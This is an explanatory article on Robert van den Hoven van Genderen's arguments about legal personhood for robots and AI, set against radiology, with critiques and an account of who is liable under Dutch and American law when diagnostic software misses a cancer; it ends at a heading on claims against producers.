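# Robert van den Hoven van Genderen on legal personhood for AI in medical settings

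## The chapter, its author and the legal terms it uses

Legal personhood is the status of being able to hold legal rights and duties. In modern law, every living human being has it, and so do companies, foundations and states. Machines do not have it, and a robot or a computer program is something that persons own and use. In *Does Future Society Need Legal Personhood for Robots and AI?* (2019), the Dutch technology lawyer Robert van den Hoven van Genderen asked whether the law should one day treat some machines differently. His chapter appeared in a textbook on artificial intelligence (AI) for radiologists, the doctors who read X-rays and other medical scans.

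### The author and the textbook

When he wrote the chapter, van den Hoven van Genderen directed the Center for Law and Internet at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam and was managing partner of the law firm Switchlegal Lawyers. Before that, according to Weblaw's profile *Robert van den Hoven van Genderen*, he ran regulatory affairs for the telecommunications companies BT Netherlands and Telfort, handled information policy for the Dutch employers' organisation, and advised the Council of Europe and NATO on privacy. He later became professor of AI and robot law at the University of Lapland and president of the Dutch Association for AI and Robot Law, according to PONT Data&Privacy's *Hoven van Genderen, Robert van den*. His background is in telecommunications, privacy and internet law rather than medicine.

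*Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging* (Ranschaert, Morozov and Algra, 2019) is a textbook edited by three radiologists for radiologists, medical physicists and IT specialists who wanted to understand and use the new software. Most of its twenty chapters are technical, covering how neural networks learn to recognise structures in images, how to prepare scans as training data and how to validate a finished program. One of the book's examples is screening for diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina caused by diabetes. The last part discusses what AI means for radiologists' work and training.

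### What the chapter covers

Van den Hoven van Genderen opens the abstract by asking whether a society that deals with autonomous robots every day will need to give them a legal capacity comparable with personhood if they become sentient. He then asks whether such robots must understand the legal consequences of what they do.

Van den Hoven van Genderen compares the expected capacities of AI with the rights and duties of humans, companies and states, and considers how far free will, intelligence and consciousness explain why humans have legal personhood. He also uses animals as a comparison. He asks whether AI could ever be sentient or will always resemble the man in philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which someone answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book, without understanding any Chinese.

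The abstract then discusses the reluctance to give machines any legal status. Van den Hoven van Genderen attributes this partly to fear of losing control and to a human conviction of superiority, and asks whether a human must always be "in the loop", supervising the machine and able to step in. The abstract ends with civil liability (the duty to compensate a victim), criminal liability (exposure to punishment by the state) and the European Parliament's 2017 resolution on robotics.

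The abstract does not mention medical imaging, and none of the 55 works in the reference list is a radiology paper. The list ranges from Hobbes and Bodin on sovereignty and representation to two books by Isaac Asimov. The chapter relies heavily on two law articles, with about forty of its 150 notes referring either to Ngaire Naffine's 2003 article on who counts as a person in law or to Lawrence Solum's 1992 article on legal personhood for artificial intelligences. The few notes that come close to medicine concern topics such as molecular machines and a safety standard for personal care robots. Readers therefore have to work out what the argument means for diagnostic AI, which is software that analyses patient data (here mainly medical images) and reports a finding.

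Van den Hoven van Genderen uses "robot" and "AI entity" interchangeably, so his discussion also covers software with no body, such as a program that reads scans on a hospital server.

### The earlier writings behind it

Van den Hoven van Genderen notes that the chapter builds on his earlier articles and presentations. The earliest and most medical of the related texts is *Machine Medical Ethics and Robot Law*, a chapter in van Rysewyk and Pontier's collection on the ethics of care machines, *Machine Medical Ethics* (2015). In it, he asked who is responsible when a surgical laser cuts wrongly because of an internet fault outside the surgeon's control.

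Van den Hoven van Genderen argued that a surgeon who makes a bad incision cannot blame the knife or its producer. He contrasted this with a surgeon who leaves the operation to a laser that has gathered the medical data and the patient's records by itself, and with a computer that chooses the patient's medicines from a database. With such a device, he wrote, "no natural person is involved, except for the patient".

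In 2015 he answered that this changes nothing fundamental. He agreed with M. B. Voulon, who had written a Dutch dissertation on automated contracting, that every legal effect of an autonomous system is attributable to the person or company that chose to deploy it. A producer remains liable for a defective product. He conceded only that an unintended disturbance of the system could reduce the liability of the person who deployed it, much as an employer might be partly excused if a human representative "went berserk".

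That concession is awkward in the laser case. If the internet fault reduces the surgeon's liability, the laser had no defect and the machine itself can never be liable, the patient may have to bear part of the loss unless whoever ran the network has to pay. He did not follow the case that far, but he rejected any halfway status for machines, including a *sui generis* one, a new legal category made for one kind of entity, with only the rights and duties its function needs.

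Two years later he had changed his mind on that point. Van den Hoven van Genderen (2017), in *Robot as a Legal Entity, Legal Dream or Nightmare?*, reused a good deal of the 2015 text, including the passage on Voulon, but with a different ending. In 2015 a machine "can never have a legal responsibility as such". In 2017 it can bear none "until there is a degree of legal personality", and a *sui generis* standard for certain autonomous robots has become a possibility. ("Legal personality" is his other term for legal personhood.)

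A month later he repeated the new view for a general audience in *Artificial people* (Robohub, 2017). He wrote that industrial robots, which carry out instructions in a defined process, have no legal capacity, and that a machine needs it only when it takes part in society. His example was a care robot that has to make arrangements with physicians and suppliers.

Two book chapters followed in 2018. The abstract of *Do We Need New Legal Personhood in the Age of Robots and AI?* shares whole sentences with the 2019 abstract. The other chapter, on legal personhood "in the age of artificially intelligent robots", appeared in the *Research Handbook on the Law of Artificial Intelligence*. The chapter in the radiology textbook is therefore a version of a general argument about robots that he had already made to lawyers. His only text dealing directly with imaging is a statement on the ethics of AI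 in radiology that he co-signed in 2019.

### Persons, objects and legal acts

A **natural person** is a living human being, considered as a holder of rights and duties. No test of intelligence or competence applies. Van den Hoven van Genderen quotes German law, under which legal capacity begins with the completion of birth, so newborns and patients in a coma both qualify.

People who have legal status may still be limited in what they can do with it. In the Netherlands, he observed in the 2015 chapter, someone under eighteen can buy a sandwich or a bicycle, but for a car or a house the parents have to act as representatives. Until a reform that Parliament passed in 1956, married women there could hold rights but could not freely exercise them, because they lacked full competence to perform legal acts. The distinction between holding and exercising rights matters for machines too, because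 the law can grant personhood and still restrict it heavily.

An **artificial legal person** is a non-human entity, such as a company, foundation or state, to which the law gives rights and duties. For example, a hospital set up as a foundation can own its building, employ radiologists and appear in court as claimant or defendant, although human directors and staff must make the decisions and sign the documents. Van den Hoven van Genderen traces the idea to the foundations that maintained temples in ancient Egypt, and his favourite Dutch example is the East India Company of 1602. He also cites the American philosopher John Dewey, who in 1926 called the corporation a "right-and-duty-bearing unit" and added that not every legal proposition true of a man is true of a corporation. A company cannot marry or vote, and its owners can sell it, split it or wind it up.

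In this legal sense, "person" does not mean "human". In the notes to the 2019 chapter, van den Hoven van Genderen cites a 2014 chimpanzee case from a New York appeals court. The court quoted a judge's view that legal personhood comes from ascribing rights and duties to a subject, not from the subject being human.

A **legal object** is a thing that persons own, use and are responsible for, and that has no rights or duties itself. The scanner is a legal object, and so at present is the software that reads its images. The line between persons and objects is not always clear. A company is a person, yet its owners can sell it as if it were an object. Under Dutch law, animals are not things, but most of the rules on things still apply to them, subject to laws that protect animals.

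A **legal act** is an act intended to change legal relations. Buying a sandwich is a legal act because both parties intend to exchange money for ownership of the sandwich. Much conduct has legal consequences without being a legal act in this sense. For example, a driver who hits a cyclist may owe compensation but did not intend to create a debt. Van den Hoven van Genderen blurs this distinction in the 2015 chapter by extending the term to acts "without an intended purpose".

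The narrower meaning is more useful for medical AI. A care robot that orders supplies for a patient performs something very like a legal act, and someone has to decide whose contract it is. A program that marks a shadow on a lung scan as harmless makes no contract and transfers nothing, so if it is wrong, the legal question is about harm. This application to imaging is an inference from the definition that van den Hoven van Genderen does not draw in the 2015 or 2017 texts. It suggests that his best example of a machine in need of legal status is quite different from what a radiologist uses.

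### Liability for harm

Liability here means a duty to pay for harm. Four forms of it matter for a medical error.

| Form of liability | Ground for the duty to pay | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fault liability | One's own carelessness caused the harm | A radiologist rushes through a chest scan and misses an obvious tumour |
| Strict liability | The law assigns the risk to someone, with no need to prove carelessness | In many countries a dog's owner pays for a bite even after taking every precaution |
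| Product liability | A defect in a product caused the harm | A scanner with a faulty part gives a patient too much radiation, and the manufacturer pays |
| Vicarious liability | Someone acting on one's behalf caused the harm | A hospital pays for the mistake of a radiologist it employs |

More than one form of liability can apply to a single injury. A patient may, for example, have a claim against the radiologist for fault and against the hospital as employer. Product liability in Europe is strict in that the victim need not show that the manufacturer was careless. The victim must still show that the product was defective, and with software this can be harder to prove than carelessness.

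Van den Hoven van Genderen calls strict liability "risk liability". In 2017 he gave the example of self-driving car makers, who at the time accepted responsibility for errors of their automatic control systems. He doubted they would continue to, given the cost and the growing difficulty of tracing damage to the producer alone.

Vicarious liability interests van den Hoven van Genderen because an autonomous machine somewhat resembles an employee. In a note to the 2019 chapter, he cites the Principles of European Tort Law, a non-binding model code by legal scholars, which make a person liable for "auxiliaries". He thinks the word suits robots, but concedes that the code's drafters had people in mind. He also cites the Draft Common Frame of Reference, another model text, which further requires the employer to keep at least some abstract possibility of directing the auxiliary's conduct through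 binding instructions. That requirement becomes harder to meet as machines become more independent.

### Why personhood and liability are separate questions

Personhood is a status that an entity has in law, while liability is the obligation to pay for a particular harm. A company has both, since it holds rights and can owe damages, and a scanner has neither. A young child is a person from birth, with rights to property and inheritance, but has little or no liability. In the Netherlands, children under fourteen are not liable for harm they cause, and the claim goes to their parents.

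Van den Hoven van Genderen records in another note that American law before abolition treated slaves as persons when it punished them for crimes, but denied them most of the rights of persons. This grim example shows that a legal system can assign duties and rights separately.

The one firm connection between personhood and liability is that a machine could not be liable in its own right without at least some degree of personhood, because only a person can owe money. Van den Hoven van Genderen came to say this in 2017. Making a machine a person would not settle whether it, its owner or its maker has to pay for a given injury. A victim also does not need the machine to be a person to recover compensation. For example, a patient injured by a faulty scanner can claim against the manufacturer, and perhaps the hospital.

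## When a machine should become a legal person, on his account

In the 2017 article, van den Hoven van Genderen asks whether a future society could function without giving autonomous machines any legal personality, and he suspects that it could not. He argues that the law has made non-human entities legal persons before, when society needed them, and that an entity's legal status depends on what it does and how independently it does it, not on biology. Because some robots will perform legal acts with no human in control, he concludes that the law may have to give those robots a limited *sui generis* status, but only if there is a social and legal need for one.

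Van den Hoven van Genderen writes that a robot that does not function autonomously is a product, and the question of legal personality does not arise. Even an autonomous system remains a legal object as long as lawyers can trace responsibility for it to a known person or company. The case for a new status begins when they cannot, which he expects to happen more often as machines deal with other machines.

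### Precedents for non-human persons

Roman law recognised *universitates personarum*, bodies similar to corporations or colleges of officials, as having their own identity and legal personality. Van den Hoven van Genderen describes the Dutch East India Company as a clear example of law adapting to social and economic needs, and adds that American law later extended part of the Bill of Rights to companies. These legal persons have different powers because the law fits them to each entity's purpose. He expects the same for robots, since no single set of rules could cover everything from a vacuum cleaner to a sex robot.

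The history shows that legislators can create new kinds of person. Chesterman (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality*, agrees that most legal systems could do this for AI, but argues that being able to do it does not show they should. He also points out that artificial persons are usually groups of human beings, with a few exceptions such as temples in India and a river in New Zealand.

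Visa Kurki (2019), in *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences*, argues that even idols and rivers are not legal persons, whatever a legislature or court declares, because they lack ultimate value and so cannot hold claim-rights (rights to have someone else do or not do something). Some human groups can hold such rights because they are a shared project of human beings. If Kurki is right, the East India Company is a precedent only for people acting together, so it does not support legal personhood for a machine acting alone.

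Legislatures are free to ignore such a strict test, but courts may not be much easier to persuade. In *AI as Legal Persons*, Novelli, Floridi and Sartor report a 2020 study of American case law by the legal scholar Banteka. The conditions for personhood that courts cited most often were a basis in statute (45%), the right to sue and be sued (15%) and, third, being an aggregate of individuals, which an AI system is not. The precedents would therefore help a parliament that wanted to create a legal status for machines, but would offer little support to a lawyer who asked a court to recognise one without new legislation.

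### Free will, intelligence and consciousness

Van den Hoven van Genderen discusses free will through the film *Bicentennial Man*, in which a robot asks a court to recognise him as a human being. The court refuses because a robot cannot die, and years later the robot returns with a body that can die. One argument in the film is that anyone who wishes for freedom can be free. Van den Hoven van Genderen finds the step from autonomy and free will to natural personhood "certainly not watertight". He accepts that humans are responsible for their actions because they can decide freely. But the legal status he has in mind would not make the robot a natural person, so he does not need to settle whether the robot is free.

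His philosophical support here is weak. He presents a quotation as the jurist Rudolf von Jhering's view of who can have rights, but the passage is from Kant and is about sense perception.

He limits intelligence to what an individual needs to take part in society, including an understanding of the consequences of one's acts. The Turing test, proposed in 1950, instead measures whether a questioner who exchanges written messages with a machine takes it for a human. In 2017 he expected virtually every robot to pass soon, but wrote that passing would not by itself create legal responsibility. He gives no separate reason, but one follows from his argument: a convincing conversation does not show that society needs the machine to own property or make contracts.

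Chesterman gives another reason for caution with his example of Eliza, a 1960s program that turned users' typed sentences back into questions. Some users insisted that Eliza had understood them even after they learned how it worked.

Consciousness is more prominent in the later writings. The abstract of *Do We Need New Legal Personhood in the Age of Robots and AI?* (2018) starts from the growing number of activities "with legal effect" that AI systems perform. The abstract of *Does Future Society Need Legal Personhood for Robots and AI?* starts instead from sentient robots and brings in the Chinese room, Searle's argument that running a program is never enough for understanding. The 2017 article does not mention that argument.

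If legal personhood depends on need and function, as Van den Hoven van Genderen argued in 2017, Searle's conclusion does not prevent a machine from qualifying. A company is a legal person even though it understands nothing beyond what its people understand. But if a machine must itself understand the consequences of its acts, Searle's conclusion would exclude every machine that merely runs a program. Van den Hoven van Genderen could avoid this by counting reliable behaviour as understanding, though he does not say so in either of his 2017 texts.

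### Animals and Roman slaves

Dutch law protects animals mainly by imposing duties on people, and makes abuse and neglect criminal offences. Van den Hoven van Genderen asks whether the same regime should apply to robot pets and companion robots, which would protect them without making them persons. He also notes that some people want to go further for animals. In the chimpanzee case he cites in *Does Future Society Need Legal Personhood for Robots and AI?*, the Nonhuman Rights Project argued that chimpanzees can bear some duties and responsibilities. The court disagreed and refused to treat the chimpanzee as a person.

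Animals are a poor model for the robot in his argument, because people protect animals largely because they can suffer, while the robot needs legal status so that it can do business.

Roman slaves are a closer comparison in legal technique, though they were human beings whom the law wronged. A slave was property, yet he could represent his master, conclude transactions and appear in court as a witness, and his master could free him. Van den Hoven van Genderen notes that scholars were already comparing software agents with slaves in 2001.

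The example of the Roman slave may support his opponents' case more than his own. Slaves were property but could conclude transactions, so a machine may not need personhood to do so today, as Pagallo (2018) concludes in *Vital, Sophia, and Co*. A Roman head of household could give a slave a *peculium*, a sum of money or property to trade with, which made the slave accountable in business to some degree without making him a legal person. Pagallo suggests that a digital *peculium* could make robots accountable in the same way.

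### A guardian and a certificate

People who lose their mental capacity remain persons, but a guardian acts for them. Van den Hoven van Genderen sees this as a possible "safety valve" for robots. The law could give a robot a more independent status and, if necessary, bring it back under a guardian or receiver, who would also guide its further development. He finds another model in the directors and shareholders who supervise a company.

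Requiring a guardian fits awkwardly with the reason for giving a machine legal personhood. Novelli and colleagues explain that an AI system with a status like a minor's would be protected against harm but could not make contracts independently, while one with a status like a company's would have few protections but a general capacity to contract. A care robot that needed its guardian's consent for every order would save little work. The guardian would therefore have to step in only after something went wrong, and someone would first have to notice the problem. Van den Hoven van Genderen does not say who would do this in a hospital.

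His other safeguard is some form of certification before the robot starts work, which he thinks will probably be necessary to decide whether it may perform legal acts. He thinks the permitted acts should vary with the robot's function. In the Robohub article, he sets the standard above the level of the Turing test. The robot must also understand moral and legal norms, add value to society by performing its task, and have a "socially acceptable dynamic intelligence", meaning roughly that it responds well to changing circumstances.

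An examiner would probably struggle to test whether a machine understands legal norms. The closest standard in the notes to *Does Future Society Need Legal Personhood for Robots and AI?* is ISO 13482, which covers the safe design of three types of personal care robot: mobile servants, physical assistants and machines that carry people. A robot could meet that safety standard without being fit to sign a contract.

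### The formula

Van den Hoven van Genderen condenses his criteria into a formula:

R = ai.mn > hi = rp

In a note he explains that a robot's autonomous artificial intelligence, multiplied by social demand, exceeds human intelligence, which creates a need for legal personality. He does not define each abbreviation. "Ai" and "hi" evidently stand for artificial and human intelligence, while "mn" and "rp" probably stand for the Dutch terms for social necessity (*maatschappelijke noodzaak*) and legal personality (*rechtspersoonlijkheid*).

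Suppose a program reads mammograms, the X-rays used to look for breast cancer, better than a radiologist, with the radiologist's ability set at 1 and the program's at 1.2. If social demand is also 1, the product is 1.2 and the program qualifies for personhood, but if demand is 0.5, the product is 0.6 and it does not. He gives no unit for demand and no scale for intelligence, so a lawmaker cannot tell from the article which figure to use. It is also unclear whether skill at one task counts as intelligence, since the same program could not do simple everyday tasks.

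Multiplication would also let a weak program qualify. If demand were 3, a program only 0.4 times as good as the radiologist would still qualify, because the product is again 1.2. This result conflicts with his own view that a machine needs enough understanding to take part in society.

"Demand" is ambiguous too. A hospital short of radiologists may want software that reads mammograms, but it doesn't need the software to own property or owe money. The rest of the article supports the narrower meaning, a need for the legal status itself. In that sense, demand for the mammogram program is close to zero, and so is the product, however well the program reads mammograms.

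Multiplication correctly shows that neither ability nor need is enough without the other. But the formula fails as a calculation and works only as a slogan for two conditions: the machine must be capable and independent enough, and society must need it to have a legal status. The slogan also fits the precedents badly, since no company became a person by being more intelligent than a human.

### Diagnoses and legal acts

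Van den Hoven van Genderen argues that a robot that acts intending to change legal relations must have a status beyond that of a legal object. Medicine is a hard test for this claim because the most independent medical machines may perform no legal acts. He predicts that medical robots will decide to operate based on their own analysis, without involving people. Such a robot would be highly autonomous, but surgery is a physical act rather than a transaction.

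Reading a scan is not a legal act either, even when it has legal consequences beyond a claim for harm. A suspicious mammogram, for example, may oblige the hospital to inform the patient and may entitle her to further treatment. The law attaches these consequences to the finding whether or not anyone intended them.

His care robot, which a social service sends to someone's home, does more than the mammogram program. It manages the household, orders products and services, gives physical support, analyses medical problems and even performs medical procedures. He does not sort these tasks by legal type, but his definition allows it. Ordering dressings from a pharmacy is a legal act because it creates a duty to pay, while concluding that a wound is infected is a finding, like the mammogram program's. The robot could therefore need some legal capacity to place orders but none for its medical work.

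On this reading of his definitions, his argument fits the care robot much better than the program that reads mammograms, though added functions could make the difference less clear. If the program also booked a second scan at an outside clinic, the booking would resemble his example of a search robot that reserves a seat by exchanging codes with another robot, but the diagnosis would still not be a legal act.

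The care robot's orders may not require a new kind of legal person. Chesterman notes that in high-frequency trading, algorithms already make agreements with each other on behalf of ordinary persons. Autonomy can complicate matters when something goes wrong, such as a mistaken order, but he thinks the law can resolve this without creating new persons. On van den Hoven van Genderen's own account, the robot remains a legal object because the social service that sent it is easy to identify. To support personhood, he would need an example in which nobody can tell on whose behalf the machine acted.

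### Legal agents without full personhood

Pagallo argues that much of the debate confuses two kinds of status. The first is legal agenthood, which means that the law recognises what an entity does in contracts and business and holds it accountable. The second is full legal personhood, an independent status with constitutional rights. He points out that the European Union existed for almost two decades without its own legal personality.

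Humans have full personhood for reasons such as dignity, consciousness and the capacity to suffer, while the reason to give robots agenthood is to make transactions efficient. Pagallo recommends that policy makers consider registries, insurance or a modern *peculium*, and drop full personhood for the foreseeable future. He accepts the legal scholar Lawrence Solum's point that nobody can rule out AI persons on conceptual grounds alone. But in 2018 he found that robots lacked most of what the status usually requires, such as self-consciousness and the ability to suffer.

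Van den Hoven van Genderen wants a graded status, limited to the competences a robot needs for its task, and concedes that what society needs may not be legal personality as it now exists in law. In the notes to *Does Future Society Need Legal Personhood for Robots and AI?* he records the objection that a status modelled on natural persons would give robots human rights, including rights to dignity and pay. He also quotes a passage about the many gradations between limited and full legal capacity from Pagallo's 2013 book.

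The remaining dispute is whether the machine itself can be a debtor. Suppose a care robot orders €500 worth of dressings from a pharmacy. If the robot spends from the social service's account, the service owes the €500 and the robot is a tool with a budget. If the money belongs to the robot and the pharmacy can sue the robot, it has a legal duty of its own. Pagallo mentions giving robots capital without any personhood, but does not explain who would own the capital.

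Novelli and colleagues distinguish two views of legal personhood. On the singularist view, an entity is a legal person if it can hold a single right or duty, so the robot with a debt qualifies. On the cluster view, a person must be able to hold a large bundle of legal positions, such as owning property, making contracts, going to court and answering for wrongs, so one debt is not enough. The robot's situation is the same on both views, and lawyers would disagree only about what to call it. Van den Hoven van Genderen's *sui generis* status is easiest to understand as a small bundle whose size depends on the robot's job.

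### Conditions and degrees

The sharpest disagreement is over moral status. In *Appropriateness and Feasibility of Legal Personhood for AI Systems* (2018), Zevenbergen, Finlayson and colleagues name five necessary conditions in the abstract but develop only four. They discuss the social condition only as a concern about AI that people cannot tell apart from humans.

| Condition | What Zevenbergen and colleagues require | Van den Hoven van Genderen's position in 2017 |
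|---|---|---|
| Technological | People can tell where a particular AI system begins and ends | He asks whether a robot is a system, a unique entity or a species, and leaves the question open |
| Economic | Lawmakers know who gains and how society benefits | He requires a social need but does not ask who gains |
| Legal | There is evidence that current law is insufficient | He requires a legal need |
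| Moral | The system can suffer in some form and reason about its own existence and duties | He does not require this, because function and autonomy decide |
| Social | Society can assess the concerns that human-like AI raises | He expects government and parliament to have to accept any new status |

Zevenbergen and colleagues concluded that none of the four developed conditions was met in 2018. Machines have become far more capable since, but that does not determine where a system ends or whether existing law is inadequate. Boundaries would be hard to draw if, for example, two hundred hospitals ran copies of one image-reading program and its maker updated them all overnight. A legislature would have to decide whether it had created one person or two hundred, and whether they were still the same persons after the update.

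The moral condition is less convincing as a requirement for every kind of legal person, because companies do not feel pain. Zevenbergen and colleagues reply that a corporation can suffer financially and consists of people who can reason about its duties. But if losing money counts as suffering, a robot with its own bank account could suffer too. Van den Hoven van Genderen relies on function instead, which is more consistent, at least for a status that serves only commercial purposes.

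More recent writing has moved from broad personhood towards degrees of status. Novelli and colleagues find that publications on the subject increased after 2017, and that many are pessimistic about granting AI a wide range of rights. EU law now treats AI as a product, and Novelli and colleagues expect courts to hold back from recognising AI as a legal person unless legislation requires it, or unless AI systems first gain acceptance by filling social roles over a long period, as corporations did. Van den Hoven van Genderen makes a similar point by quoting the Dutch lawyer Tjong Tjin Tai, who wrote that law must eventually yield if the facts depart from it for too long.

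Novelli and colleagues also suggest that legal autonomy could depend on risk. A virtual assistant that handles routine, low-stakes tasks might receive a limited legal status, while systems in higher-risk uses might receive less autonomy. That would reverse the order his formula implies. A program that outperforms radiologists at finding cancer would score well on intelligence, but it would be among the last to receive any legal independence because a mistake could kill a patient.

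## Who answers for a diagnostic error while AI is a legal object

A legal object cannot owe money, so a person or an organisation has to answer for its mistakes. In the 2017 article, van den Hoven van Genderen keeps the rule he shares with Voulon that whoever puts an autonomous system into service answers for its effects. He adds that their liability should depend on how much control they have over the system.

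The two parts of this rule can conflict. A hospital that installs software to read X-rays is responsible because it chose the software. But it may have little control over how the software reaches its findings, and the maker can change the software with an update. If the hospital's liability shrinks with its control, someone else must pay the rest of the damages, or the patient bears the loss.

The producer is the obvious party to hold liable, but van den Hoven van Genderen doubts that producers will keep accepting strict liability as systems become more autonomous. The self-driving car in his example also depends on the designer of its algorithm, road managers, a weather service and outside data suppliers. Diagnostic software can likewise depend on many contributors, including the hospitals that supplied scans for training and the people who labelled them.

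Later in 2017, he wrote about robots and legal personhood for Dutch radiologists in the magazine of their professional society, the NVvR. He listed the parts of the Dutch Civil Code that might fit a robot by analogy, including the rules on employees, independent contractors, movable things and animals. Under each of these rules, someone else pays for the harm, such as the employer or the animal's owner. Dutch law therefore has several ways to make a person pay for what a robot does, although none of these rules was written for software that reads scans.

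### The 2019 radiology statement

Two years later, van den Hoven van Genderen and 17 co-authors wrote a statement for seven European and North American societies in radiology, imaging informatics and medical physics. *Ethics of AI in Radiology* (Geis, Brady and colleagues, 2019) contains the full text. Most of the 18 were radiologists, including Erik Ranschaert, who also co-edited the textbook with van den Hoven van Genderen's chapter. Because the statement is a collective text, no single sentence in it can count as his own view.

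The published summary, *Ethics of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Geis, Brady and colleagues, 2019), leaves ultimate responsibility with human designers and operators "for the foreseeable future". It describes legal responsibility for harm as "still in flux" and expects a "risk liability system", or strict liability, to evolve, but does not say whether designers or operators would carry the risk.

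In the full version, Geis and colleagues ask whether AI itself should be liable for its actions. They call this primarily a legal question and answer that humans are liable for now. Their section on liability does not discuss legal personhood.

They give one example of how liability might shift. If software sharpens a low-dose CT scan but hides a small, important feature in the process, they think the developer should bear more of the liability than the physician. This fits van den Hoven van Genderen's idea of scaling liability to control, because a radiologist cannot notice something the image no longer shows. Elsewhere they want developers to answer for foreseeable bad outcomes on grounds of negligence. This is fault liability, which is harder on patients than the risk liability they predict.

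### A missed lung cancer

Suppose software labels a chest X-ray normal, and a year later doctors find that the patient has lung cancer. Who is liable depends on what the radiologist did. It helps to compare this case with one in which no human looked at the image and another in which the software flagged the cancer but the radiologist overruled it.

Under Dutch law, the patient's main claim rests on the treatment contract. Van Kolfschooten and Wijne (2024), in *Diagnosticeren met AI en de aansprakelijkheid van hulpverleners*, conclude that a claim for harm involving AI does not differ fundamentally from one involving any other medical technology. The doctor or hospital that made the contract must act as a good care provider would, and also answers for the people it uses to provide that care.

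A hospital is liable for failures on its premises even when the patient's contract is with an independent doctor. The patient can therefore usually claim from the hospital without first working out which doctor made the mistake. According to Slabbers, in *Aansprakelijkheid en regelgeving rond artificiële intelligentie in de zorg*, care providers cannot limit or exclude their liability to patients, but they can agree with the software seller that it will reimburse them.

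| What happened | Who could be liable | Ground | What the patient must prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| The radiologist agreed with the software | Radiologist, treating doctor, hospital | Careless reading of the X-ray | A competent radiologist would have questioned the result |
| No human looked | Hospital, perhaps the producer | Careless reliance on software, or unsuitable or defective software | Someone should have looked, or the software was unsuitable or defective |
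| The radiologist overruled the software | Radiologist, treating doctor, hospital | Careless rejection of the warning | A competent radiologist would have followed it up |

The patient must also prove that the delay caused harm. Van Kolfschooten and Wijne regard this as a problem in all cases of late diagnosis, with or without AI, because nobody knows how the disease would have developed with earlier treatment. Dutch courts can respond by compensating the patient for a lost chance. For example, if the patient would have had a 60% chance of survival with prompt treatment and the delay reduced it to 20%, the compensation could reflect the lost 40 percentage points.

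#### The radiologist agreed

Van Kolfschooten and Wijne work through a similar fictional case. A radiologist uses AI to look for tumours that have spread to the lungs, and reports that there are none. He has overlooked important messages from the software because he does not know it well enough. Six months later the patient is seriously ill, and the tumours turn out to be visible on the old scan.

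In their analysis, the radiologist had a duty to judge the software's output critically and compare it with the other information about the patient. The lung specialist who requested the scan is liable for the radiologist's carelessness as if it were his own, and may himself be at fault if the result did not fit the patient's symptoms. The hospital shares the liability, and would be separately at fault if it had not trained its staff properly.

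A doctor can agree with a wrong result without being careless. As van Staalduinen explains in *Computer says N0?* (2025), a court asks whether a reasonably competent colleague could have made the same decision with the same information. If the tumour was so faint that most radiologists would have missed it, the claim for carelessness fails.

The patient will usually need an expert to show what a competent radiologist would have seen. Dutch law helps a little by requiring the care provider to hand over the patient's file and explain in detail how the radiologist used the AI output.

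#### No human looked

If no radiologist was involved, the patient's simplest argument is that one should have been. Slabbers writes that AI may currently support treatment decisions but not take them over, and she lists inadequate checking of AI output among the errors that make liability likely. The EU's AI Act also requires organisations that use high-risk systems, including diagnostic software of this kind, to assign human oversight to competent people, although these rules are still being phased in. A hospital that let software clear chest X-rays alone would therefore probably be careless, and the patient would not have to explain why the software failed.

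This argument would weaken if the medical profession came to accept software that works alone. The Dutch guideline on diabetic retinopathy already has a section on automated screening with AI. If relying on the software was reasonable, the patient can use a different rule, which makes a care provider liable for using an unsuitable aid unless holding the provider liable would be unreasonable.

Van Staalduinen argues that this rule does not require carelessness. He relies on a 2020 ruling by the Dutch Supreme Court on PIP breast implants. Nobody expected doctors to test the chemical composition of the filling, but using an implant with faulty filling could still be a breach of their duty to the patient.

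Slabbers interprets the court's 2020 rulings more favourably for doctors. In her view, a care provider who used AI in line with the professional standard has not failed the patient, even if the software later proves defective. The two interpretations lead to opposite results when a respected program has a hidden fault. Van Staalduinen's interpretation fits the implant ruling better, since careful doctors could not have detected the implant's fault either. But Slabbers is right that liability for failing AI will remain unsettled until courts decide such cases.

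Even on van Staalduinen's interpretation, the patient must show that the software was unsuitable. His test is whether a competent doctor who knew about the property in dispute would still have used the software. Suppose the program misses 5 out of 100 lung cancers and radiologists miss 10. A doctor who knew this might well prefer the program, so a patient whose cancer was among the 5 would probably have no claim on this ground. The result would be different if the program failed on images from one type of scanner and nobody had noticed, because no competent doctor would knowingly use it with that scanner.

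There is also a technical obstacle, because the rule applies to "things", which the Dutch Civil Code defines as tangible objects. Van Kolfschooten and Wijne argue that AI systems should count as things, partly because the software in their cases is built into physical machines. This argument is weaker for a program on a hospital server. They also argue that the law should not treat two medical devices differently when doctors use them for the same purpose, and this argument applies to any diagnostic software.

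#### The radiologist overruled the software

If the software correctly flagged the cancer and the radiologist dismissed the warning, the patient has little reason to sue the software's maker. The radiologist is not automatically careless either, because radiologists must judge AI output critically and reject it when they have good reason. If only 1 in 20 warnings turned out to be cancer, for example, they would rightly dismiss many of them. But dismissing a warning about a clearly visible lump without a follow-up scan would be much harder to defend.

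The warning also leaves evidence. Van Kolfschooten and Wijne expect patients to benefit from Dutch rules of evidence that took effect in January 2025 and give them a right to see relevant data, such as the software's logs and its record of correct and incorrect results. After a round table with lawyers, hospital managers, patients and regulators, the NVvR reported that doctors most need to be able to show that they acted carefully. A radiologist who recorded why they rejected the warning would be better able to show this.

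In the United States, a jury may decide whether the radiologist was careless. Bernstein and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, tested how jurors might react. They had 1,334 adults read a short account of a radiologist whom a patient was suing for missing either a brain bleed or a cancer. Some participants read that the radiologist had used no AI, others that the AI had also missed the abnormality, and others that the AI had found it.

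In the cancer case, about 79% of participants sided with the patient when the AI had found the cancer, compared with 64% when the AI had missed it too. In the brain bleed case, 73% and 50% did. The AI's agreement gave the radiologist almost no protection in the cancer case, since 65% sided with the patient when there was no AI. Participants were more lenient when they learned how often the AI was wrong. They read short descriptions and did not discuss the case with other jurors, so the percentages do not predict real verdicts. But they suggest that, of these situations, an American radiologist is worst off after overruling a correct warning.

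These results could encourage radiologists to follow the software even when they have doubts. Price, Gerke and Cohen, whom van Staalduinen discusses, worry instead that liability law encourages doctors to use AI only to confirm standard treatment, because a doctor who follows unusual advice that turns out badly is more exposed to liability than one who gave the standard treatment.

### The claim against the producer

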